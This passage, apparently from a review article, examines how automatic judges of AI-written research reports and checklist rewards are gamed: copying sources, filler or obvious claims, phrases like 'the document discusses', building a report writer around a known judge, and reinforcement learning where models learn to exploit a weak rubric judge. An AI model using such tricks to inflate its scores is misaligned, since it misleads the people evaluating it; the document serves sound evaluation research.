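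Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used newer models, with a 70-billion-parameter reference judge and training judges of 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived and tested a rule for the largest true gain a developer can achieve, which grows roughly in line with

√min(log M, K)

M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the judge, and K is the KL divergence, or d² in the earlier formula. Once K passes roughly log M, further pressure brings no reliable gain and may do harm. More data raises the ceiling only slowly. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, the range in the experiments, raises √log M by about 40%. The rule fitted the results closely, but log M without the square root fitted almost as well in several tests, so the evidence that the ceiling rises slowly is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

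Neither experiment had people judge the final answers, and both used judges trained on preferences. A checklist's authors choose its items rather than learning them from M comparisons, so developers can't use the 2026 rule to work out how strongly they can safely optimize for a coverage score.

### Where the arguments fail

Work on coverage can also improve accuracy. Finding a missing item often means reading a source, which may reveal an error elsewhere in the draft. Suppose each hour on coverage also provides half an hour's worth of checking. A writer who cares only about coverage then covers every item and corrects 75% of the errors, for a quality of 87.5. The best possible split, eight hours on coverage and two on checking, gives 90. Leaving accuracy out of the score therefore lowers quality by 2.5 points, compared with 25 in the earlier example.

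Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for cases where effort on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier. The displaced amount in their formula then becomes negative, and the measured task should be rewarded more than its own value would justify. How far this applies to a report depends on the checklist. A writer has to consult a source to satisfy an item on current sales figures, but not to satisfy one that a model can answer from memory.

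Mild pressure to raise the score may do little harm or even some good. In the ten-hour example, moving from five hours on coverage to six raises the score from 75 to 84 and lowers quality only from 75 to 74. If the writer began with two hours on coverage, moving to five would raise both the score and quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a small enough rise in the proxy is a real improvement if the proxy contains the attributes that matter most at present and the machine wastes nothing.

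The trade-off also disappears if nothing is scarce. With 20 hours, the writer can cover every item in ten hours and spend the other ten checking. Checking doesn't raise the coverage score, but it no longer lowers it, so even a slight concern for accuracy is enough to make the writer check. Computing time may become cheap enough to put some research agents in this position. Readers' attention will remain limited, so padding can still make a report worse even if it takes no effort to produce.

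### What only experiments can settle

Theory predicts fairly clearly that if a developer trains a model hard on coverage alone, the qualities that compete with coverage for length, computing time or attention should get worse, while those that come with good coverage should hold up. Adding accuracy to the score should help, but less if accuracy has a small weight.

The size of the effect has to be measured. The ten-hour example uses an invented number for how many corrections an agent gives up for each extra item, and no theorem gives the real one. Training experiments with additive checklists can estimate it and show whether an ordinary training run reaches the peak of the curve. The judge's errors are easier to study, since that requires only altered texts and no training.

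## Experiments that alter a text and watch its score

A simple way to test a judge is to change a text in one known way and score it again. If the change makes the text worse but the score doesn't change, the judge doesn't detect that fault. If the score rises, the judge rewards the fault, and a system tuned to the score could learn to produce it. Because the researcher made the change, there is little doubt about which version is better. The method doesn't show how often real systems make the same change.

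The three oldest tests, from 2023 and 2024, are now mainly of historical interest because their scoring models are long out of date. They are still useful for the faults they exposed and the fixes for them.

### Copying the source

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called ALCE. A system receives a question, retrieves 100-word passages from a large collection and writes a response that cites them. ALCE grades fluency, correctness and citations separately. For one set of ambiguous factual questions, correctness is the share of expected short answers that appear word for word in the response. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant. ALCE checks for support with a model trained to classify whether one text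 implies another.

An obvious way to get a high citation score is to copy a source passage and cite it, because a passage always supports itself. Gao, Yen and colleagues tried returning the top search result as the whole answer, cited to itself, and then only its first two sentences.

| Answer | Fluency | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, given five passages | 66.6 | 40.4 | 73.6 | 63.0 |
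| Whole top passage | 20.8 | 35.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| First two sentences only | 67.2 | 18.9 | 98.7 | 98.7 |

Both shortcuts easily beat ChatGPT on citations. Gao, Yen and colleagues argue that the cheating can be detected by using the three kinds of score together, since fluency and correctness are "dramatically lower". The table supports only the weaker claim that each shortcut does badly on one of those two measures. The whole passage gets less than half ChatGPT's fluency score but is only 5.3 points lower on correctness. The two sentences are as fluent as ChatGPT's answers but get less than half its correctness score.

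The fluency result is also fragile. The measure compares a text statistically with human answers and is sensitive to length. Gao, Yen and colleagues attribute the low score to the passage's unnatural length. Human answers to these questions average 65 words. A passage trimmed to that length might have passed on fluency and kept more of its correctness than the two sentences did, but the researchers did not test one.

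Keeping the scores separate also matters, because averaging them can put the shortcut ahead. In a plain average of fluency, correctness and citation quality (itself the average of recall and precision), the two copied sentences would score 61.6 and ChatGPT 58.4. ALCE does not average its scores this way, but the headline figure of LiveResearchBench is an average of this kind.

ALCE also includes a milder test, closer to what a developer might do. Gao, Yen and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. On a sample of the ambiguous questions, this raised ALCE's citation recall by 8.6 points but recall as judged by people by only 4.6, so about half of the gain was real. On a sample of "why" and "how" questions from Reddit, the gains were 10.2 and 8.9 points, so nearly all of the gain was real. The metric held up fairly well under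 this mild selection.

Copying may have another advantage that the ALCE test was not designed to detect. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five automatic checkers of citation support, including GPT-4 Turbo, against human labels on 11 datasets. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared much of their wording with the source. They were also more likely to reject supported claims that were heavily paraphrased. A writer could therefore get a higher support score by staying close to the source's wording, even where a small change has altered the meaning.

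### Obvious and repeated claims

Programs that measure factual precision usually split a text into small claims and check each one against Wikipedia or search results. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed how easily a writer can inflate the resulting score. They fine-tuned two language models to answer normal requests for a biography with text that contained almost no information. Some of these texts stated things that are true of nearly everyone, such as that the person exists, breathes and has a name. Others repeated one easy fact in different words, such as that a certain footballer plays football.

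| Biographies | Usual factual precision | Precision with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has very little information about most people. Its text with no substance scored 28 points higher than ordinary biographies written by a far more capable model. Repetition did not work for GPT-2, probably because a model needs at least one true fact to repeat.

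CORE is the repair. It sits between the splitting and the checking, and selects which claims count:

1. It compares each claim with a list of statements that are true of almost any subject of the same kind, such as "X is a person" or "X breathes". A model estimates the probability p that the claim is true given each statement. The claim's weight is −log p, using the statement that makes the claim most probable. A claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of about 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6.
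2. It subtracts a small constant from every weight, so that a claim already implied by the list falls below zero.
3. It tests every pair of claims for overlap. If either claim implies the other, CORE can keep only one of them.
4. It checks whether each claim really follows from the sentence it came from, and requires a minimum share of the selected claims to pass.
5. It finds the set of claims with the highest total weight that satisfies these conditions, and sends only that set to the fact-checker.

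For example, a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins might yield four claims, from "was a pilot" up to "was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969". The longest claim implies the other three and carries the most information, so CORE keeps only that one, and the sentence counts as one claim instead of four.

With CORE, ordinary texts scored higher than empty ones in all six combinations of subject and metric that Jiang and colleagues tried. The largest change was on medical questions, where ordinary answers scored 83.4% and repetitive ones 87.3% with the usual method, compared with 71.3% and 1.8% with CORE. Because the ordinary answers also lost 12 points, scores with CORE are not comparable with scores from the usual method.

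Jiang and colleagues then tested dilution, the trick used in draft B. They made about half of the true claims in a set of biographies false and appended empty sentences. Under the usual metric, fewer than ten added sentences were enough for the altered biographies to outscore the originals, but under CORE they never did.

CORE's protection depends heavily on its list of obvious statements. If the list does not imply a dull claim, that claim keeps a small positive weight and stays in the set, and the final precision counts it as much as any other. A list written for biographies, for example, would not filter out "Many large companies now use AI". With a suitable list for market reports, CORE might remove all 18 filler sentences from draft B, leaving 12 claims of which 10 are true. Precision would then be 83% instead of 93%, close to draft A's 80%. But a person or a model has to write that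 list for each kind of question. The experiments also favoured CORE, because the two faults they planted were the two it was built to remove, and Jiang and colleagues warn that other tricks may still work.

### Empty phrases

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, studied the related problem of whether a summary is consistent with its source document. They tested six automatic metrics. Five used models trained for tasks such as question answering or comparing two texts, and for the sixth, they prompted GPT-4o-mini to give a score.

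To find phrases that might raise scores, they looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the top fifth of summaries under each metric. One result was the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document. Neither contains information about the document's subject.

When submitted in place of a summary, these phrases scored more than 0.2 points above the real summaries on four of the six metrics. Appending them to a real summary added 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting a factual error. In one hand-picked example, the score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49 when the fragment followed it. The gains were often larger than the score difference between summaries by strong models such as GPT-4 and those by much weaker ones.

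The prompted GPT-4o-mini judge's scores barely changed, so switching to a general-purpose language model was the fix here. But such a judge may rely on information from its training instead of the document. When Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini documents rewritten to contradict well-known facts, it scored an unsupported but true summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases. With accurate documents, it scored the unsupported summary higher in 0.2% of cases. The effect is small, but it would matter more for a research report whose purpose is to present something recent or surprising.

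### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have tested newer judges on related faults, but none of those described here exactly repeats the three older tests. The closest is *BabelJudge* (2026). One of its tests pads an answer with repeated sentences, which makes the answer longer and strictly worse, so a judge that prefers the padded version is rewarding length.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested 14 judges on research agents' work. In its tests on finished reports, a language model planted one fault in one passage of a report and left the rest unchanged, and two people with graduate-level training confirmed that the fault was there. Each judge then scored the sound and faulty versions separately. The best judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, gave the sound version a higher score in 47.5% of 200 pairs. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120B did so in 46.5%, GPT-5.4 in 38% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35%, so a newer or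 larger model was not reliably a better judge.

These figures count ties as failures, and a single local fault may not be enough to change an overall mark, so they do not show that the judges did worse than guessing. But ties still make gaming possible, because a writer who saves effort by leaving an unsupported claim in the text loses nothing if the judge gives both versions the same mark. Stronger models released since then may detect more faults.

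Scoring one report at a time may be part of the problem. Liu and colleagues found that judges working this way often tied reports of clearly different quality or put them in the wrong order. Dense tables and numbers also impressed the judges, who overlooked whether the figures were correct or traceable. Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *ReportLogic*, altered reports to test judges of logical quality and found that wordiness often swayed off-the-shelf models. To address this, they trained a dedicated judge that must comment on eight aspects of a report's logic before giving a verdict. The magic phrase may no longer work on general-purpose models, but length and a show of detail still seem to.

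### A judge that does its own research

A judge that cannot look anything up, such as the one RACE uses to grade report quality for DeepResearch Bench, can easily miss a recent change in the law that a report leaves out. A factual-precision check that uses search results can catch an outdated claim, but it does not look for omissions. Ben Avraham and colleagues call such gaps in a judge's abilities a capability mismatch. As a remedy, they propose "capability parity", which means giving a judge abilities similar to those of the system it grades. A judge of research agents would therefore need to be able to search for evidence, check it and reason about it.

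DREAM puts this into practice in two stages. In the first, an agent with web search studies the question before grading starts. It finds the essential facts in current sources and builds a coverage checklist by turning each one into a yes/no question about the report. It also writes harder questions about the reasoning, each with a plan for what to extract from the report, what to look up independently and how to compare the two.

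In the second stage, each part of the assessment goes to the simplest judge that can handle it. A language model without tools scores the coverage checklist and the writing. An agent carries out the reasoning plans, starting from ten points and deducting for logical gaps, unsupported inferences and ignored counter-evidence. A fixed sequence of steps checks facts and citations.

The fact-check does not depend on the report's citations. A model extracts the 30 most important claims and writes neutral search queries for them. To check that inflation fell to 2%, for example, it searches for the current inflation rate, because a search for "inflation dropped to 2%" would favour pages that agree. One pass through the results collects supporting passages and another collects opposing ones. A judge then labels each claim, and the score is

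factuality = (supported + ½ × partly supported) / (supported + partly supported + contradicted)

Human raters scored the checklists made with searching higher than those made without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the coverage questions an average of 0.92 for qualities such as relevance and clarity, compared with 0.79 for questions that a language model wrote in one step without searching. For the reasoning questions, the averages were 0.93 and 0.70.

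### Outdated reports

Ben Avraham and colleagues also tested DREAM on the 20 fast-moving topics where RACE's comprehensiveness score had not distinguished current reports from outdated ones. A research agent wrote one current and two outdated reports on each topic. For the outdated reports, the researchers told the agent that its knowledge ended in January 2025 or January 2024 and removed later pages from its search results. The table compares DREAM's coverage checklist with two dimensions of RACE.

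| Average score | Current | Cut off January 2025 | Cut off January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE comprehensiveness | 50.02 | 50.04 | 44.81 |
| RACE insight | 50.54 | 48.78 | 41.68 |
| DREAM coverage | 79.35 | 44.80 | 22.34 |

RACE is somewhat sensitive to a report's age, since both of its scores fall for the oldest reports. But nearly half of the fall in comprehensiveness comes from one failed report, on Sudan's civil war with the 2024 cutoff, which scored zero on every measure. Without that topic, comprehensiveness falls by about three points instead of five.

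Individual topics also moved a lot in both directions behind the averages for January 2025. Comprehensiveness rose for ten of the 20 topics and fell for the other ten. On the US Strategic Bitcoin Reserve, it jumped from 48 to 79 when the report became outdated. Without that topic, the average would have dropped by 1.6 points, so it stayed almost flat partly by luck. DREAM's score fell for 18 of the 20 topics.

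The checklists explain the difference. For a question about the deadline for ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business, RACE's criteria cover whether the report gives the deadline and explains how it could be extended. An old report can meet these criteria with an old deadline. DREAM's checklist covers whether the report gives the deadline as January 23, 2026, and mentions the joint venture agreed in mid-December 2025.

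This also makes the test easy for DREAM. Its questions come from sources available in December 2025, so the outdated reports could not contain some of the answers. The experiment shows that the checklist works as intended, but not that 45 is the right score for a report that is 11 months behind, because nobody asked readers how much worse the old reports were. The old reports scored zero on the papal leadership question, which seems fair for reports that name the wrong pope. But several of the TikTok questions concern background that has not changed, and a lower score on those is harder to interpret.

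### Flawed reasoning

Ben Avraham and colleagues generated a sound report and a flawed one from the same source material for each of ten analytical questions. The flawed reports were equally fluent but contained circular arguments, unsupported causal claims, false equivalences or cherry-picked evidence. They scored about 9% lower on RACE on average, though several outscored their sound counterparts. DREAM's reasoning score was about 40% lower for the flawed reports.

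The gap is real but smaller than it looks. RACE scores each report relative to a reference report, using a formula that compresses differences. If the sound report was as good as the reference, a 9% fall in the final score means that the underlying marks fell by about 17%. RACE also covers more than reasoning, and a flawed argument need not make a report less readable or less complete, so a score for reasoning alone should fall further.

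RACE sometimes scored the flawed report higher, which is more telling because compression can't explain it. However, the planted flaws closely match the faults that DREAM's instructions penalize. With ten pairs, the experiment cannot show how DREAM would score reports with subtler errors, such as a valid argument from a sample that is too small.

### False claims with matching sources

In the third experiment, Ben Avraham and colleagues varied whether claims were true while giving every claim a source that appears to support it. They wrote 15 pairs of claims, each with a true version and a false one. One false claim puts the illegal share of bitcoin transactions at about 46%, citing a 2019 study, while the true version gives less than 1%. They then assembled batches of 15 claims with a growing share of false ones and ran each batch through DREAM and through FACT, the citation score in DeepResearch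 Bench.

As the share of false claims grew, DREAM's factuality score fell almost in a straight line, while FACT's accuracy stayed at about 100%, even when every claim was false. FACT measures only whether sources support the claims, and the researchers had chosen pages that did, so its result doesn't reveal a malfunction.

DREAM's result depends more on the choice of claims, which were mostly famous myths, such as a flat Earth, staged moon landings and the idea that people use only 10% of their brains. Search results are full of corrections to these, and a good language model would probably reject many of them without searching. A wrong sales figure for a small company, copied from one website to another, would be much harder to catch. A few pairs are also less clear-cut than the experiment requires. One supposedly false claim is that electric cars "may increase emissions" because of battery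 materials, which a judge could reasonably call partly supported.

### How DREAM might be gamed

Ben Avraham and colleagues tested their own metric, DREAM, on small samples, and did not train or tune a system to score well on it. The experiments therefore show that DREAM detects certain faults in texts that were not written to raise their DREAM score. Its published formulas give some idea of how a writer might try to raise the score.

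The four useless links would no longer help draft A under DREAM. It combines the share of claims with a citation (A) and the share of cited claims that their sources support (F) in a harmonic mean, 2AF / (A + F), which stays low if either share is low. Draft A's shares are 60% and 83%, for a score of 70. Adding the links changes them to 100% and 50%, and the score drops to 67. The calculation is also meant to exclude common knowledge, which would leave out much of the padding in draft B.

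The factuality score is easier to raise. Claims that the judge cannot verify drop out of the formula, so a report with 18 supported claims, two contradicted ones and ten that no search can settle scores 90% (18 of 20). A writer could therefore replace risky claims with vague or obscure ones without penalty. Padding can also raise the score. Draft B has exactly 30 claims, the most the check can include, so all of them could be counted and the draft would score 93%, as it does with ordinary factual precision. In a longer report, the platitudes might be left out in favour of more important claims.

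Length may help with coverage as well, since the checklist has no penalty for extra text. When Ben Avraham and colleagues graded three open-source research agents, the one with the best coverage, Smolagents, also wrote the longest reports, averaging 3,000 to 3,700 words compared with 1,400 to 1,800 for the others. Smolagents may have covered more because it found more, but the comparison did not control for length.

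In the same comparison, LangChain's agent attached sources to roughly three-quarters of its claims. It had the highest citation score of the three agents but the lowest factuality score, 45. Smolagents, which rarely cited anything, scored 58 on factuality.

Changing the judge affects these rankings less than it affects the scores. Ben Avraham and colleagues repeated the grading with two other language models, and the agents ranked in the same order on every measure except writing quality. But Smolagents' score for source reputation was 9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 61 with DeepSeek V3.2. A developer who used that score as a training reward would be training the agent to choose websites that one particular model rates highly.

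A judge that uses a search engine can be misled by errors in the search results. If a false figure dominates the results, the research agent and the judge may both find it and agree. Searching also makes each assessment slower and more expensive. This matters little for a benchmark with 100 questions, but it is a serious obstacle in training, where a judge may have to score many thousands of reports.

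## Systems built with knowledge of the test

In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built a working report writer using knowledge of the judge that would grade it, and measured how much each piece of that knowledge affected its score. Several of the researchers had helped develop the judge. In the experiments described earlier, the judges graded texts that researchers had altered or deliberately emptied of content.

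### The judge and the report writer

The judge, Auto-ARGUE, is an automatic version of a grading scheme from *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024). It has a list of nuggets for each request, each one a question with its accepted answers. It checks every sentence of a report against this list and against the documents that the sentence cites. Dietz and colleagues used four of its measures:

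- nugget recall = nuggets covered / nuggets on the list
- nugget density = nuggets covered / sentences in the report
- relevant sentences = sentences that contain a nugget / all sentences
- citation support = citations that support their sentence / all citations

Nugget recall is a coverage score. Nugget density is much the same as checklist answers per sentence, so plain padding would cost points here.

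The test material came from a 2024 pilot at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST. It has 19 report requests, including one on lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, and ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi with English translations. Assessors read the relevant documents in the original language and wrote 10 to 20 nuggets per request without help from a language model. This was essential because a list written by one model may resemble another model's list regardless of what readers want to know.

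The report writer, Crucible, also works from nuggets:

1. It retrieves documents on the request and uses them to write its own list of questions and answers.
2. It searches the documents for passages that answer each question.
3. It condenses each passage into one self-contained sentence that cites the document.
4. It keeps up to 1, 5 or 20 sentences per question, depending on the length of the report, and joins them together.

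The result is a string of separate facts. Many readers would want an argument that connects them, which none of the four measures covers. The same model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote Crucible's reports and acted as the judge.

### Knowing the measures

Crucible scored 16% to 100% higher than GINGER, another nugget-based system, which was designed for a different task and a different judge. This is the weakest of the results, because the two systems differ in many other ways. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, their paper on Crucible, that GINGER's released version produces no citations, so they had to add some afterwards. Crucible's lead was much smaller over BulletPoints, one of the best systems in the original pilot, with a nugget recall of 0.584 against 0.508. But without filtering, Crucible had worse citation support than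 BulletPoints (0.595 against 0.835).

### Knowing the judge's prompts

In the next test, Crucible ran every candidate sentence through Auto-ARGUE's citation check and discarded those that failed. This raised citation support by 18% to 20%. Another filter used the judge's nugget-matching prompt to discard sentences that did not answer a question on Crucible's own list. It raised nugget density by 11% to 140% and the share of relevant sentences by 3% to 7%. Nugget recall usually fell, because a filter can only remove sentences.

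In these runs, a bug had removed the instructions from Crucible's extraction prompts. Dietz and colleagues used the corrected prompts in the paper on Crucible and report a larger effect for short reports. Applying both checks raised citation support from 0.595 to 0.932, while recall fell from 0.584 to 0.562.

Some of this gain is probably real, but the score can overstate it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Crucible has 100 candidate sentences and their sources support 60 of them. The judge accepts 90% of the supported sentences and mistakenly accepts 20% of the unsupported ones. The filter then keeps 54 supported sentences and 8 unsupported ones, so true support rises from 60% to 87%. The judge's score, however, rises from 62% to 100%, because the judge has already approved every remaining sentence. (A real judge's answers vary slightly between runs, so the score would be a little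 lower.) The report is better, but the score no longer reflects the 8 unsupported sentences still in it.

Dietz and colleagues inspected the output and concluded that most of the original citations had not been wrong. The filter tended to select sentences whose sources stated the point clearly, and such citations are also easier for readers to check.

### Knowing the nuggets

For the last test, Dietz and colleagues gave Crucible the assessors' list in place of its own, and nugget recall rose by 44% to 59%. When Crucible also had the judge's prompts, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four measures.

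Dietz and colleagues do not regard these scores as real achievements. Crucible still had to find the answers in the documents, and its reports did contain what the assessors wanted to know, so they would be useful to someone with exactly those 10 to 20 questions. But the scores are not evidence that Crucible can identify the important questions on its own, which is a large part of writing a report on a new subject.

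A leak of the whole checklist is the extreme case, but the checklists for LiveResearchBench and DeepResearch Bench II are public, so anyone who builds an agent for either benchmark can do what Crucible did.

### What people thought

The main experiments had no human grades, but Dietz and colleagues read two reports on the Roundup lawsuits, one from basic Crucible and one from the version that had access to both the prompts and the nuggets. They disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. The basic report had a wide range of figures on pending cases, lost cases and settlements, while the other named the parties more clearly. One member of the team found the filtered citations more faithful and was less suspicious of errors. A single pair of reports, read by the people who built the system, is limited evidence, but if a near-perfect score reflected higher quality, they should have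 found it easier to choose.

The team also entered Crucible in TREC 2025. In the RAGTIME track, where Auto-ARGUE did the grading, filtering raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99. In the RAG track, people judged the citations, and Crucible's precision ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tracks had different requests, documents and scoring rules, so the difference between 0.99 and 0.80 does not measure how much the automatic judge was fooled. *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025*, by Dietz, Li and colleagues, reports that nobody judged the citations of an unfiltered run in the RAG track, so the human figures cannot show the effect of filtering. This paper also gives somewhat lower RAGTIME scores, 0.78 without the filter and 0.88 to 0.97 with it.

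A comparison within each track is more informative. Crucible extracted sentences in two ways, with and without the expected answer in the prompt. Human judges in the RAG track clearly preferred the citations from the version without the answer (0.80 against 0.69). In RAGTIME, Auto-ARGUE gave the two versions almost the same score (0.92 and 0.91). This fits the worked example, in which filtering hides the remaining differences from the judge.

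RAGTIME itself may provide better evidence. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) reports that assessors have since judged 17,071 of the 25,032 pairs of sentences and cited documents, and that a language model judged the rest. The assessors' judgments allow a comparison on the same reports.

### An earlier probe with human grades

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) covers ranked search results rather than reports, but it has human grades for every system tested. At TREC 2024, 75 systems ranked passages for a set of queries. A language-model judge called UMBRELA graded the passages for relevance, and people did the same for 27 of the queries.

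Clarke and Dietz used Kendall's tau to compare the resulting system rankings. Tau is the share of system pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. It was 0.89 for all 75 systems. They then simulated every system using UMBRELA's grades to re-order its results before submitting them.

| Best systems by human grades | Tau, original results | Tau, after re-ordering |
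|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not given | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not given | −0.40 |

For the same 60 systems, agreement drops from 0.84 to 0.63. The starting figure is sometimes given as 0.89, which overstates the drop because it includes 15 weak systems that any judge could tell apart from the rest. Agreement near the top was already poor, and re-ordering lowered it by only 0.07 among the best 20. The negative value for the top five is based on only ten pairs of systems. So the judge was already unreliable for choosing between the best systems, and using it inside those systems made this somewhat worse.

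Re-ordering also improved the results as judged by people, but it raised the automatic scores too much. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human grades.

Two real entries from Clarke's team had very different outcomes. One used a language model to re-order the organisers' baseline results, which moved them from 7th to 3rd place in the automatic ranking and from 9th to 4th in the human one. The other, a deliberate attempt to game the automatic judge, pooled results from 15 preliminary rankings and sorted them by GPT-4o's ratings. It came 5th in the automatic ranking but 28th in the human one.

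### Blind evaluation

The obvious remedy is to keep the test secret. Dietz and colleagues suggest hidden nuggets, judge models that developers cannot use, and platforms that evaluate systems blind.

Each measure protects a different score. Hiding the nuggets protects recall but not citation support, which can be checked with only a sentence and its source. In the experiments, Crucible gained little or no recall from the judge's prompts as long as it had to guess the nuggets. Keeping the prompt secret is weak protection, since Clarke and Dietz argue that developers can approximate it. Their own 5th-place entry used a prompt from an earlier paper.

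A held-out judge should work better if it makes different mistakes. In the worked example, a new judge with the same error rates as the old one, but independent errors, would give the filtered report a score of 81%. That is closer to the true 87% than the old judge's 100%. Models with similar training probably share many mistakes, so a real held-out judge's score would fall between 81% and 100%.

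*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) describes a working blind platform, though it tests judges rather than report writers. Teams can submit packaged software, which the organisers run on the TIRA service. The organisers keep the human grades secret until the evaluation cycle ends, can hide team names, and delay releasing the true rankings. In the meantime, entrants get their scores from an online service. TREC's *Call for Participation* lists AutoJudge as a new track for 2026.

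A secret scoring rule may have the same loopholes as the published ones in DeepEval and FACT, but fewer people are looking for them, and a team that suspects a test item is unfair cannot check it. If teams submit their systems as packaged software, the organisers can rerun them on new data. This recovers some reproducibility, but only the organisers can do it while the data stays closed. A commercial research agent that depends on its owner's servers and live web search would be hard to package.

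Keeping a test secret also becomes less effective over time. If an online service returns scores, a team can try many versions and keep the one that scored best by luck, so organisers need to limit the number of attempts. Once they release the grades, they need new topics. Farzi and colleagues estimate that a large evaluation campaign costs tens of thousands of dollars, and warn that models may already have been exposed to some of the topics, for example if these come from old search logs.

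### Nuggets that another model can guess

Language models can write nuggets much more cheaply than people can, but their lists may be hard to keep secret. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated nuggets by much the same steps as Crucible and used them to grade 59 RAGTIME entries, ten of which came from Crucible running on Llama. When Llama also wrote the nuggets for grading, those ten got highly inflated scores. Nobody had leaked the list, but Crucible had in effect written a similar one for itself.

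The ranking of systems based on Llama's nuggets had a tau of only 0.32 with the ranking based on human-written nuggets. With nuggets from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tau was 0.73 and the ten entries no longer stood out. Li and colleagues expect the inflation to return if someone runs Crucible on Claude. The damage to the overall ranking is less certain than the inflation, because when people did all the grading, both sets of nuggets produced a tau of 0.51 with the human ranking. Claude's nuggets did better only on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top places.

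Question lists written by people are harder to guess exactly. For a request about the Murchison meteorite, Li and colleagues paired each of the ten human-written questions with the closest one from their generator, and only two pairs clearly matched. For example, the assessor had asked how heavy the meteorite was, and the closest generated question was about the number of dust particles in it. But a system can earn the point for a question without guessing it exactly. Crucible wrote one sentence to answer the question of how many Roundup cases Bayer had lost, and that sentence also answered the assessors' question about what the lawsuits alleged.

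Working out what the requester wants to know is part of the job, and a system that does it well deserves a higher score. Correctly guessing what is on a human-written list of questions is therefore not necessarily gaming. A system that predicts another model's list, however, gets the points even if no reader cares about the questions. Keeping the list secret matters less when a human wrote it, as long as the system guesses from the request and not from a leaked copy.

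Assessors' nuggets from earlier years can help a system guess what a new test will reward. For TREC 2025, Dietz and colleagues trained a classifier on the 2024 assessors' nuggets and used it to choose among Crucible's candidate questions. In RAGTIME, nugget coverage was 0.27 when questions were chosen by how often they came up and 0.33, about the track median, when the classifier chose them. The score does not show whether the classifier learned what readers find important or only what TREC assessors tend to ask.

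Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues against the common compromise of letting a model propose nuggets for people to approve, because people who see a machine's answer first tend to accept it, even when it is wrong. In Dietz's prototype, an expert first reads anonymous system outputs and highlights or notes what matters, then asks a model to turn each note into a clear question. The model also does the repetitive work of matching questions to reports. Dietz acknowledges that reading the outputs can bias the expert, so the prototype shows them in random order. Random order does not help when every system has missed a fact, because the expert will add it only if they already know it.

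## Training models on coverage and factual-precision scores

Dietz and colleagues had to build their knowledge of the judge into Crucible by hand. Reinforcement learning makes that unnecessary, because the model learns what the judge rewards from the scores alone. Two studies trained models on coverage scores, and a third trained them on factual-precision scores. Each then graded the results by a standard not used in training.

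All three used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's score with the average for the model's answers to the same question. A fault that every answer shares therefore has no effect on training.

### A judge that gives too much credit

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had its own weighted checklist, and the reward was the ordinary additive coverage score.

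In both medicine and science, they trained one model with a weak judge and another with a strong judge. For comparison, they used a panel of three reference judges: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items. The strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields.

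With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. To see what the model was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its marks every 25 training steps and looked only at items that the training judge had just started to credit:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited items that all three reference judges reject / weight of all newly credited items

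With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise as the small one when trained on medicine with the weak judge.

The rate covers only new credit, not the whole answer. As real gains run out, the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the new credit, even if they become no more frequent. The panel scored the medical model trained with the weak judge at 25% before training, 38% at its peak and 36% near the end, so most of the real improvement survived. The model's score on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark with doctor-written checklists, rose from 21.4 to 29.3 and then slipped to 27.7. The decline looks like the start of the fall in Gao and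 colleagues' over-optimisation curve. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 on HealthBench and stayed close to that score.

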